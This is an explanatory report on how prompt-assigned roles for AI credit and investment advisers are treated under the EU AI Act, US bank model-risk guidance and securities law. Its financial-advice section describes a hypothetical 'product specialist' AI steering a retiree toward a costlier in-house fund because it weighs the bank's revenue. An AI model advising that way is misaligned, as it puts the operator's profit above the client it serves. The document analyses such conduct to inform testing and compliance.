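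Suppose the bank's prompt begins "You are Clara, Example Bank's loan adviser", and customers see that name on the screen. Under the name test, the bank has arguably put its name on the vendor's system, even though this changes none of the system's decisions. The argument is weaker if the prompt names the bank but nobody outside the bank sees the name. Article 25 lets the bank and the vendor avoid the dispute in this situation by allocating the provider's duties by contract.

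Much of this has to be inferred from the Act's wording. The May draft repeats the three tests without applying them to prompts, and in it the European Commission says that separate guidelines on Article 25 are in preparation. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reposts a list of planned guidance that includes the Article 25 guidelines and another document on substantial modification, both due in 2026.

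### Why a prompt does not change the model

The Act treats a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, separately from the AI systems that businesses build with it. Since August 2025, model developers have had their own duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data. A business that modifies a model can take on those duties for its modified version. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that this should happen when the modification takes more than a third as much computing power as training the original did.

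Assigning a role in a prompt involves no training and does not affect the developer's other customers, so our bank cannot become the provider of the underlying model by writing a prompt, however long. But the system also includes the software and instructions around the model, and the bank has changed those. A prompt can therefore substantially modify the system even though it leaves the model unchanged.

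Article 53 still requires the developer to inform businesses that build on its model about what the model can and cannot do. This information will rarely cover how the model behaves in the role of a cautious risk manager, so the credit system's provider has to find that out.

### Testing a system with several roles

A provider of a high-risk credit or recruitment system checks its own compliance, without an outside inspector. The Act requires the provider to know how the system performs in each role, though it does not require every role to produce the same decisions.

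Article 9 requires a risk-management process that continues throughout the system's life, with tests before launch against measures and thresholds fixed in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. For a system with several roles, the provider should apply its thresholds to each role, not to the average. If *e*(*r*) is the error rate in role *r*, *R* is the set of supplied roles and *t* is the highest acceptable rate, the condition is

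$$\max_{r \in R} e(r) \le t$$

Suppose a vendor tests three roles on 2,000 old loans, of which 1,800 were repaid and 200 were not. The vendor has decided in advance that the system may refuse at most 15 per cent of the borrowers who repaid and approve at most 50 per cent of those who did not.

| Role | Good borrowers refused | Bad borrowers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral analyst | 144 (8%) | 80 (40%) |
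| Helpful loan officer | 90 (5%) | 110 (55%) |
| Cautious risk manager | 468 (26%) | 40 (20%) |
| Average | 234 (13%) | 77 (38%) |

The average across the three roles passes both tests, but only the neutral analyst passes both on its own. Before testing again, the vendor would have to drop the other two roles, adjust their pass marks, or justify different limits for them. The vendor should also compare protected groups within each role, since a role can have an acceptable error rate overall and a bad one for a minority. Testing on old loans makes every role look somewhat better than it is, because the data include only people whom a lender once approved.

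A vendor that builds on somebody else's model and trains nothing has to apply Article 10's detailed data rules only to its test data. This is much less work, but the test files still have to represent the people the bank will assess. For example, files from salaried borrowers in Munich will not show how the cautious role treats self-employed applicants in rural Portugal.

Under Article 13, the vendor must give deployers instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The instructions must also list any changes that the vendor planned at the initial assessment. They are the natural place to list the supplied roles, the test results for each, and the edits a customer may make. A bank that stays within these limits, which it knows in advance, can show that it has not modified the system.

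Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it, understand its limits and override it. It also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A confidence score is a poor safeguard here, because Asaad and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence hardly varied with the role. The vendor could instead show the loan officer which role produced the recommendation and flag files on which two roles disagree.

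The vendor also has to run its tests again when the model's developer releases a new version, because the words "cautious risk manager" may have a different effect. Article 25(4) requires a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access they will share. A sensible agreement would include notice of model updates.

### When customers write their own roles

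Some products let the customer describe the assistant it wants in a text box. The vendor cannot test everything a customer might type, but Article 9 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. A vendor that gives a bank such a box can foresee that someone will type "approve as many loans as you can".

The safest design keeps customers' text out of the decision. The vendor writes and locks the assessor's prompt, and the customer's role goes only to the model that writes letters or answers questions. Customers lose little, since most of them probably want to set the role for tone and branding.

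If customers' roles do reach the assessor, the vendor can build a test into the product. Before a new role goes live, the software runs it on a fixed set of files, compares approvals, errors and differences between groups with the limits in the instructions, and blocks the role if it fails. The vendor has then planned for a range of results rather than specific role wordings, so any role that passes should count as a foreseen change under Article 3(23). No court has considered this argument, but it follows the definition closely.

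The vendor also needs to know how reliable such a gate is. It could draw 300 customer-written roles at random, let them through the gate, and then check each one on a much larger set of files. If none fails, the vendor can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of similar roles would fail, since the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of roles tested. This estimate doesn't cover unusual or malicious roles. For those, the vendor could use Tripathy and Buckmann's method of having a second model search for harmful wordings.

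A vendor may prefer to forbid customers from changing the assessor's role, so that a bank that changes it becomes the provider. A regulator is unlikely to accept this if the product has an editing box and the sales brochure invites customers to "make it your own", for the same reason that a chatbot maker's empty disclaimer fails.

### What the deployer must do

A bank that remains a deployer has fewer duties, but several are relevant to the choice of role. Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to intervene, monitor the system and keep its logs. If the bank has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the bank must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. The bank must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions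 about them, but it need not tell them which role the system has.

Deployers must also ensure that any "input data" they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The Act defines input data as data that a system is given and bases its output on. Read literally, this definition includes the role. But "representative" describes applicants' files much better than it describes a role, so a regulator would probably rely instead on the deployer's duty to follow the instructions for use.

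Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using a high-risk system. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone using an Annex III system for credit or life and health insurance. Our bank must therefore make this assessment, but an ordinary private employer with an AI recruiter does not have to. The bank must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, how humans will oversee it, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then notify the regulator of the results.

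An assessment that describes "an AI credit tool" without mentioning its role would omit much of what determines the risk. If the bank assessed the helpful role and later switches to the cautious one, different people will be refused. The bank must update the assessment when it considers that any of these elements has changed, and it could hardly conclude after such a switch that none had. The duty to update applies even if the vendor supplied both roles and the switch does not legally count as a modification.

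### Special rules for financial institutions

EU financial law already requires banks and insurers to have internal controls, so the AI Act lets them use those controls to meet some of its requirements. Under Article 17(4), a financial institution that is a provider can meet most of the duty to have a quality-management system by following the existing financial rules. It must still meet the Act's separate requirements for risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents. Article 26(5) similarly lets financial institutions that are deployers meet the duty to monitor the system by following the financial rules. Under Article 74(6), the national financial supervisor usually enforces the Act for these institutions.

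This relief applies to paperwork and organisation. A bank that becomes a provider must still meet the requirements on accuracy, instructions and human oversight for every role. The vendor gets no relief unless it is also a regulated financial institution.

Some banks also use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against possible losses. Under the European Commission's draft, a system used only for this is not high-risk, but one that also scores individual applicants is. If the bank uses two separate systems, only the scoring system is high-risk, even if one system's output feeds into the other. A bank could therefore give a model a very pessimistic role to estimate losses across a whole portfolio without triggering the high-risk duties, but those duties would apply if it used the same system and role to decide on individual loans.

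### Using sensitive data to test for bias

To find out whether the cautious role widens the gap between ethnic groups, the bank needs to know its applicants' ethnic origin. The GDPR generally forbids businesses to process such data. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed the data to detect and correct bias. It made no such exception for deployers, although a deployer can cause the bias by picking the wrong role.

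The amending regulation, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, closes this gap with a new Article 4a. The European Union explains in the preamble that bias can also result from what deployers do and from systems that are not high-risk. The exception now also covers deployers of high-risk systems and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The processing must still be exceptional and strictly necessary, and the old safeguards still apply. Among other things, the business must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough, restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it when it is no longer needed.

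Because of the rule against sharing sensitive data, the bank should not add ethnic origin to the files it sends to a model on another company's servers. It can run the ordinary files through the model under each role, then match the decisions with the sensitive data in its own secure database to calculate the gap between groups.

Article 4a permits this work but does not require anyone to collect the data, and many banks have no record of their customers' ethnic origin. Sex and age are not special categories under the GDPR, so a bank with an ordinary legal basis could already test for gaps by sex or age.

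### Which duties apply today?

The EU published the amending regulation on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It postponed the start of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, those in Annex III, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight prohibited practices; staff training in AI, relaxed in 2026 |
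| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general starting date, with the high-risk duties postponed |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk classification under Annex III; duties of providers and deployers, including Articles 9 to 15 and 25 to 27 |
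| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices |

In December 2026, our bank does not become the provider of a high-risk system by giving a chatbot a lending role, and the AI Act does not yet require it to test the role. The GDPR and discrimination law already apply to the bank's decisions. The bank can already use Article 4a, because the EU made this new exception available early so that businesses could prepare.

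The bank must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though the original duty was to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. The product manager who edits the prompt would be an obvious person to train.

The Act already bans a few roles. It prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission interprets this ban as covering job interviews. An employer therefore may not tell a model to act as "a recruiter who can tell when candidates are nervous" and have it watch video interviews. The ban does not cover a model that reads only typed answers, because the Commission does not count typed text as biometric data, though it does count keystroke patterns.

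Under Article 111(2), a system launched before the high-risk rules apply is covered by them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One passage of the European Commission's draft puts the cut-off at the date when the high-risk rules start to apply, while another still gives the old date of 2 August 2026. The first fits the postponement better. The Act's preamble equates a significant change with a substantial modification, so the analysis of the four edits also applies here. If our bank launches its cautious assessor in 2027 and never changes it, the bank may avoid the high-risk duties indefinitely. Replacing the role with a fairer one in 2028 could bring the whole system under the Act, so the bank has a reason to keep a bad prompt.

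## What do bank supervisors expect when a role changes a model's output?

Banks have used statistical models to judge borrowers for decades. In 2011, American supervisors published detailed advice on testing such models and controlling changes to them, and much of that advice suits an assigned role. But in April 2026 the supervisors replaced it with looser guidance that excludes generative AI, which includes language models. A bank that changes its AI loan officer's role must therefore design most of the controls itself, although its supervisor can still act if poor controls make its lending unsafe.

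### How banks manage model risk

Model risk is the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or used wrongly. For bank supervisors, a "model" can be a simple credit-scoring formula or a large AI system. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) explains how to manage this risk. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The guidance is no longer in force, but it is still a good introduction to the method.

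A bank starts with an inventory, which lists each model's purpose, inputs and restrictions, the people responsible for it and the dates of its tests. Under the 2011 guidance, any variation that needed its own tests went on the list as a separate model. If our bank's inventory has a single line for "AI loan assessor", a reader cannot tell that the assessor has two roles and refuses far more people in one of them.

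Validation means checking that a model does its job. The bank examines the design, monitors the model in use, and compares its predictions with what borrowers did. Examining the design includes sensitivity analysis, in which the bank changes an input slightly and looks for unexpectedly large changes in the output. To test an assigned role, the bank could replace the word "cautious" with "prudent". If approvals then fall from 525 to 430 out of 1,000, the system is unstable, regardless of which number is better for the bank. Switching from the cautious role to the helpful one is not this kind of test, because the bank expects that change to matter.

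The Federal Reserve and OCC also said that a bank claiming its model was conservative had to define and measure that conservatism, since an adjustment that looks conservative may have the opposite effect. A model assigned a cautious role, for example, might reject self-employed applicants with small debts but approve salaried applicants with large ones. The bank would then make fewer loans and still have a higher default rate.

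The agencies wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have no stake in its success and have enough authority to get it changed. They observed that employees who use a model are less likely to question results that benefit them. Our bank's sales team will probably complain if the cautious role turns away good customers but has little reason to complain if the helpful role approves bad ones. Someone whose bonus does not depend on lending volume should therefore review both roles.

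Only approved people could alter a model's code, and the bank had to log every change. The agencies saw particular risk in spreadsheets and other tools that employees build for themselves. A prompt in a shared document poses the same risk, because a product manager can edit it without going through the bank's normal software checks.

Banks keep monitoring a model after launch, and the 2011 guidance called for them to review each one at least once a year. One useful sign is how often employees overrule the model. If our bank's loan officers reverse 30 of every 100 refusals made under the cautious role, and most of those borrowers repay, the role probably needs to change.

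### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text. The Federal Reserve published it as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks that use many complex models or do unusual business. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new approach as more flexible. The agencies kept the ideas of independent challenge, monitoring and validation, with validation normally done before a model is first used. They dropped the annual review, the instruction to list some variations as separate models, and the request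 for a log of code changes. The OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models, including its appendix on compliance.

Banks do not have to follow the guidance. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote says they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) makes the limit clearer by ruling out criticism only for non-compliance "alone". An examiner could not criticise our bank merely for leaving a role out of its inventory. But if the bank switched to an untested sales role and lost heavily on the loans it approved, the examiner could treat the lack of testing as an unsafe practice.

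Another footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so our bank's language model is not covered. The guidance's principles still apply to other kinds of AI, such as conventional machine learning used to produce a credit score. For anything the guidance does not cover, the agencies say a bank's own risk management and governance should guide the controls.

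Even without this exclusion, the definition of a model would be hard to apply to a language model. It covers complex methods that turn data into "quantitative estimates". A credit score out of 100 is a quantitative estimate, but a recommendation to refuse a loan, with a paragraph of reasons, may not be.

The guidance can still apply indirectly to an assigned role if the language model only summarises loan files for a conventional scoring model. The guidance covers the scoring model, and the agencies treat the quality of its inputs as part of its risk. If a new role changes the summaries, the bank should therefore test the scoring model again, even though nobody has altered it.

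The agencies also planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC (2026) announced in April that the request would come "in the near future". On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a note by the consulting firm CRA, still described it as planned.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), which introduced a more specific framework that its examiners can use when they review a bank's AI. The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from an executive order and uses it for everything the law previously called artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots. The law firm Goodwin had expected something like this since the spring, as it explained in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

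Examiners can use the framework now. It is not a draft, although the OCC calls it a "living document" and plans to update it regularly. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework creates no expectations for banks, and they do not have to assess themselves against it. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), nevertheless treats it as a guide to what examiners may consider.

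The OCC lists credit decisions first among the activities that examiners may review. It suggests that controls should be stricter where a failure could have more serious consequences, whatever the technology. In its example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. By the same reasoning, a one-line change to our bank's loan assessor may need more testing than a new system for writing internal memos.

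Under the framework, as Morrison Foerster explains, a bank may document what a system is for, what it is not for, who may use it, which data it can access, and when a person must review or suspend it. It may do this before launch and again after a material change. Our bank could record that its assessor, in the role of a cautious risk manager, may judge personal loans of up to $25,000 but not mortgages, and that a loan officer must review every refusal of an existing customer. If the bank then gave the assessor the helpful role, it would have to decide whether the change was material enough to need a new record.

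The OCC distinguishes between an employee who approves each decision before it takes effect and one who watches the system and can step in. The second employee needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. Someone who sees only a daily total of refusals could not intervene for an individual applicant, and might not notice for weeks that the system's role had changed.

The OCC's approach to testing starts with how important the system's use is. Ordinary model-risk principles "may be instructive", but a bank can adapt them to systems whose answers vary or whose models a vendor keeps updating. The OCC groups testing with documentation, vendor risk and internal audit under "assurance", meaning evidence that the controls still work. For an assigned role, that evidence would include the exact prompt, the test results and any vendor notices of a new model version. The framework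 describes what a bank "may" do, so a bank that keeps none of this evidence has not broken any rule in it.

### State and British supervisors

Many American banks have a state supervisor as well as a federal one. In September 2026, the umbrella group for state supervisors published a guide to examining AI. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the guide gives examiners questions to ask, documents to request and tiers of risk, and that state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of the country's banks. Most of these banks are far below the $30 billion threshold, so the state guide may affect them more than the federal guidance does. A small bank that has bought an AI loan assessor should be ready to show a state examiner which roles it uses and how it tested them.

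Britain's approach is broader. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Its definition of a model covers qualitative outputs, so a written recommendation to refuse a loan can count, and generative AI is not excluded. The regulator expects these banks to identify their models, rank them by risk, validate them independently and make a senior manager responsible for the whole process. If our bank were British and covered by SS1/23, it would find it much harder to argue that its AI loan officer did not belong in its model inventory.

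### A new model, a change or a setting?

Suppose our bank is a large national bank that chooses to apply the usual model-risk controls to its AI loan officer, although the American guidance doesn't require this. It needs to decide whether a new role counts as a new model or a new setting, because a new model usually goes through far more checks.

The argument for calling a new role a new model is that two roles can have different error rates and refuse different people, so a bank learns little about one by testing the other. The bank would therefore have listed them separately under the 2011 inventory rule, even if they shared all their code. The main objection is the amount of work. Five roles for each of four loan products would make 20 entries, and the bank would have to review all of them whenever the vendor updated the language model. Cross-references and shared tests would reduce this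 work, but some of the entries would differ only in a word or two.

A model change is a more natural description when the purpose and the files stay the same and only the instructions differ. The 2011 guidance called for banks to validate material changes before using them. "Material" should refer to the effect on decisions, since a short edit can change many of them. Switching our bank from the helpful role to the cautious one reverses 255 decisions in every 1,000. If the average loan is $12,000, that is about $3 million of lending for every 1,000 applications. Approval rates alone can hide changed decisions. With a new wording, the bank might still approve 525 people but reject 60 it would have approved before and approve 60 others instead, which changes the result for 120 applicants.

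The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to validate every component of a model, including the part that delivers "assumptions and data". A bank's product team might prefer to treat the role as a user setting or as an input like the loan amount, but calling it an input does little to exempt it from validation. An instruction to be cautious is closer to an assumption about how to lend than to a fact about the applicant.

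The product team has a better case if the bank has already tested and approved every role on a short list. Choosing a role then changes decisions only within limits the bank knows. But the bank still needs a rule for who chooses the role and when, because letting loan officers choose case by case could lead to disparate treatment.

The sensible classification therefore depends on what the edit does and whether the bank has tested it before:

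| What the bank does | How to treat it | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces "cautious" with "prudent" | Minor change, if the decisions hardly differ | Rerun old files and log the edit |
| Switches from a helpful to a cautious role | Material change | Validate the new role and approve the switch |
| Turns the loan assessor into a debt collector | New model | Add an inventory entry and validate it for debt collection |
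| Chooses a role from a tested menu | Setting | Confirm that the rule for choosing roles allows it |

The 2026 guidance supports the treatment of the debt collector. When a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies recommend that it consider analyzing the new use further and reviewing the existing controls. The guidance does not discuss roles, though, and a bank could reasonably classify some of these edits differently. Testing the role before it affects applicants matters more than how the bank classifies the edit.

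### Controls for the bank's roles

Each role needs a named owner. The 2011 guidance made the model owner, usually in the business unit, accountable for how the bank used the model and how well it performed. For our bank, the owner should be someone like the head of consumer lending, who sees both the complaints from rejected applicants and the losses on bad loans, rather than the product manager who edits the prompt and may see neither. Whether a regulator can hold the owner personally responsible is a separate legal question.

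The product manager can still propose a new wording but should not be able to publish it. An independent reviewer tests it and the owner approves it before it goes live. The bank's software should store the old and new text, the reason for the change, the test results, the names of the people involved and the exact time of the switch. It should also be able to restore the previous role quickly. These controls have to cover every place where a role can be set, including message templates and the vendor's settings, because the role may not be in the system prompt.

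If defaults suddenly rise, our bank may want to adopt the cautious role the same day, before full validation. Under the 2026 guidance, an urgent business need may justify using a model this early, with limits or closer monitoring. The bank could apply the new role only to loans below $5,000 and have a loan officer review every refusal until validation is finished.

The bank should test every permitted role and retest them all when the language model changes. One method is a parallel run, in which the system assesses live applications in both roles but the bank acts only on the old role's decisions. The bank can compare the two sets of decisions immediately, but it must wait to learn who repays. For models that predict distant outcomes, the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended early-warning measures, which for a loan could include a missed first payment. A parallel run cannot show whether applicants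 approved only under the new role would repay, because they never receive loans.

Banks also need to look beyond average results. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring under the OCC's framework may cover rare events that could cause serious harm, so the test files should include unusual applicants, such as someone who has just moved from abroad or who earns income from several small jobs.

Loan officers should choose from a menu of tested roles. Any free text should go only to a separate model that drafts letters, not to the one that assesses applicants, as with roles that a vendor's customers write.

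If the role comes from a vendor, the bank may not be allowed to see the prompt. Under the 2026 guidance, the principles of model-risk management still apply to vendor products, and sound practice includes documenting, justifying and evaluating any customisation. The 2011 guidance recommended relying more on sensitivity analysis and comparisons with other models when the vendor kept its code secret. Our bank could run the same past files under each role on the vendor's menu and compare the decisions with those of its existing credit score. It should also insist on notice before the vendor changes a role's wording, so that it doesn't use a role it hasn't tested.

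### Does the exclusion leave a gap?

American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not fit language models but took a risk by not replacing it. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found the 2011 guidance to be a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, and infers that the label "guidance" does not reduce what examiners expect. This inference is too strong, because the Act, which lets Congress overturn agency rules, defines "rule" broadly enough to include many non-binding documents. But the article is probably right that examiners will keep asking how a bank controls its AI, even without an agreed standard for the answer.

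The OCC's November framework fills part of the gap. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons. The framework does have a compliance component, in which the OCC recognises that AI can make outcomes harder to explain and leaves banks' legal duties unchanged. But the framework is non-binding, so it does not oblige our bank to check whether the cautious role widens the disparity between groups.

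Supporters of a flexible approach worry that fixed rules would soon be out of date. The American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby group, welcomed the April guidance, saying it makes room for responsible innovation. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* accepts that banks must adapt faster than regulators can write rules, but insists that they still manage the risk. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker 2026), by a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have tools for checking that AI systems operate safely.

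Loan defaults take time to appear, which supports the case for flexibility. A bank may need two years of repayments to judge a role properly, but the vendor may replace the language model several times in that time. A rule that required two years of results before any change of role would in practice prevent the bank from correcting a bad role.

That is a reason to be flexible about tests, but not to exempt banks from keeping records. Whatever language model it uses, a bank can record who changed the role, the old and new wording, and how the change affected the model's output on a fixed set of files. The 2011 controls on changes would have needed little alteration to cover this. In a response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company proposed an evidence file for important AI systems that would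 include model versions, prompts, retrieval sources and the points at which a human gives approval. The company has a commercial interest in such checks, but the list is short and would probably still apply after most of the models it describes have been replaced.

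## How does financial-advice law treat an AI adviser's role?

A business that gives investment advice has less freedom than a lender, which may be strict or generous with everyone as long as it obeys discrimination law and gives accurate reasons. The adviser's recommendations must vary with the client, because a 25-year-old and a pensioner need different investments, but not with interests the adviser keeps hidden. An AI adviser's assigned role can cause both kinds of variation at once, and the client sees only the final recommendation.

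Suppose our hypothetical bank also sells investments, and a 62-year-old woman uses its app to ask about the bank's own Growth Fund. She has $60,000 in savings, hopes to retire at 67 and could not easily recover from a large loss. The fund charges 1.8 per cent a year. The bank also runs an index fund with a similar mix of shares and bonds that charges 0.2 per cent. If both earn 5 per cent a year before charges, after five years she would have about $70,200 in the Growth Fund or about $75,900 in the index fund.

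As a "fiduciary adviser" (a fiduciary must put someone else's interests first), the model compares the charges and recommends keeping a year's expenses in a savings account and putting the rest in the index fund. As a "product specialist", it praises the Growth Fund's managers and recommends investing the whole $60,000 with them. A real model's answers might not differ so clearly between roles, but the example is useful for comparing the rules.

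### Evidence, fit and profit

The product specialist's answer could differ for three reasons. The model may have read the evidence about the fund more favourably, judged the client's needs differently, or given weight to the bank's income. For a product *p*, a client *k* and a role *r*, a simple formula keeps these apart:

$$S_r(p, k) = E_r(p) + F_r(p, k) + w_r V(p)$$

*S* is how strongly the model favours the product, *E* is its assessment of the evidence, *F* is the fit to the client, *V* is the bank's revenue and *w* is the weight given to that revenue. The terms match different legal duties, although a language model does not calculate its answer this way. *F* should change with the client. *E* should depend on the facts about the fund, though two honest analysts may interpret those facts differently. Ideally *w* is zero, and it should never be large enough to change the advice.

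Even a small weight on revenue can change the recommendation. On $60,000, the bank collects $1,080 a year from the Growth Fund and $120 from the index fund, so their revenues can be scored as 9 and 1. Suppose the Growth Fund scores 5 on evidence and fit together, and the index fund scores 7. The Growth Fund then ranks higher if *w* exceeds 0.25. This can happen without an instruction to "maximise revenue", because a model may have learned from its training data that product specialists recommend their employer's products.

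### American investment advisers

In the United States, the duties depend on whether the business acts as an investment adviser or as a broker. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers businesses that give advice about securities for compensation. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963) that the Act treats advisers as fiduciaries. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, explained what this means in a 2019 interpretation.

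The duty of care requires an adviser to make a reasonable inquiry into the client's circumstances and give advice in her best interest. The duty of loyalty forbids it to put its own interests ahead of hers. The adviser must eliminate its conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for her to give informed consent. If it cannot explain a conflict well enough for that, the SEC expects it to eliminate or reduce the conflict.

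If a registered adviser owned by the bank runs the app, the product specialist's answer raises problems under both duties. The bank could disclose that it earns nine times as much from the Growth Fund, and the client could accept that conflict. But her consent would not make it good advice to recommend a more expensive fund with a similar mix of investments. The bank would need a reason that relates to her, such as a feature she wants that the index fund lacks.

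It does not matter much that the bank never meant to favour itself, because the Court in *Capital Gains* was concerned with conflicts that might incline an adviser "consciously or unconsciously" towards advice that was not disinterested. That wording suits a language model, since nobody has to decide whether the model has a motive. A prompt that steers the model towards the bank's funds is a source of bias that the bank knows about or could find by testing.

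The SEC has already brought a case over how a firm profited from its automated adviser. In 2022, three Charles Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million over Schwab's robo-adviser, a service that used software to choose portfolios. Schwab had told clients that a disciplined method determined how much of their money stayed in cash. According to the SEC, the company's own data showed that the cash would reduce returns in most market conditions, while Schwab's affiliated bank profited by lending it out. Schwab settled without admitting or denying the findings. The cash level was a setting, much like an assigned role, and clients could not see why the company had chosen it.

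Human advisers' pay raises the same concern. In August 2025, Vanguard Advisers settled with the SEC for $19.5 million because it had not properly disclosed that its advisers had a financial incentive to enrol clients in a paid advice service. A bank that replaces its advisers with an AI model could truthfully advertise that its adviser earns no commission, but the advertisement would still mislead clients if the bank had prompted the model to steer them toward such a service.

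The role might also come from a vendor. In 2017, SEC staff suggested that robo-advisers tell clients when a third party helped develop or manage the algorithm, and explain any resulting conflicts. Their example was a developer that offers its algorithm cheaply but earns fees on products the algorithm directs clients to. A vendor's ready-made "income specialist" could create the same conflict without the bank noticing.

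### Brokers and Regulation Best Interest

Brokers buy and sell securities for customers, and since June 2020 the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has governed their recommendations to ordinary investors. When making a recommendation, a broker must act in the customer's best interest, without putting its own interests first. Unlike an adviser, a broker usually has no duty to monitor the investment afterwards.

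The rule applies only to recommendations. The model states a fact when it tells a client that the Growth Fund charges 1.8 per cent a year, but it makes a recommendation when it tells her "This fund would be a good home for your savings". The more closely it tailors such a remark to her age and savings, the harder it is for the broker to call it information. Calling the model a product specialist does not help the broker, because the test applies to the communication, whatever the model's job title.

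To justify the recommendation, the broker must understand the fund's risks, rewards and costs and have a reasonable basis to believe it is in this client's best interest. The SEC also expects brokers to consider reasonably available alternatives. They do not have to recommend the cheapest product, but they must have a reason for choosing a more expensive one. In October 2024, the SEC found that J.P. Morgan Securities had recommended certain mutual funds when much cheaper exchange-traded funds with the same portfolios were available. The firm had reported the problem itself and repaid customers about $15 million. Our client's case is close to that one, though her two funds are similar rather than identical.

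Regulation Best Interest was written with human salespeople in mind. It requires brokers to reduce conflicts that give "a natural person" working for them an incentive to favour the firm. A model is not a natural person, so this duty does not literally cover a prompt telling it to promote the Growth Fund. But the general duty not to put the firm first applies whoever or whatever makes the recommendation. Brokers must also eliminate sales quotas that cover specific securities over a limited period, and that provision does not mention natural persons. The instruction "Place $2 million in the Growth Fund this month" looks like such a quota even when only a model receives it.

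The fiduciary-adviser role produces a better answer here, but it does not prove compliance. A broker can assign that role and still fail to collect the information the model needs. If the model isn't given the client's tax position or debts, its recommendation will not be well-founded, even if the prompt tells it to put the client first. The title "adviser" can also mislead customers. The SEC presumes that a broker who uses it without being registered as an adviser is misleading them about the capacity in which it acts.

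### FINRA and the supervision of AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American brokers under SEC oversight, requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. In a June 2024 notice, FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. A broker must therefore supervise what its chatbot tells customers, including whether the answers are fair and balanced.

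FINRA's annual oversight report of December 2025 went further. It substantially expanded the section on generative AI, with expectations for governance, testing and monitoring, and discussed AI agents for the first time, according to a law firm's summary, Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA presents the report as a resource for firms' compliance programmes, and it creates no new duties. Regulation Best Interest remains one of its central themes, according to ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*, so an examiner has good reason to look at AI and Regulation Best Interest together.

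A broker could start by running the same test customers through every role. If the fiduciary role recommended the Growth Fund to 30 of 500 customers and the product-specialist role recommended it to 240, the firm would need to explain the extra 210 recommendations. The customers' circumstances could not explain the difference because they were the same in both runs. Some difference is tolerable, since reasonable advisers disagree about close cases, but one this large, always towards the fund that earns the firm more, would be very hard to defend.

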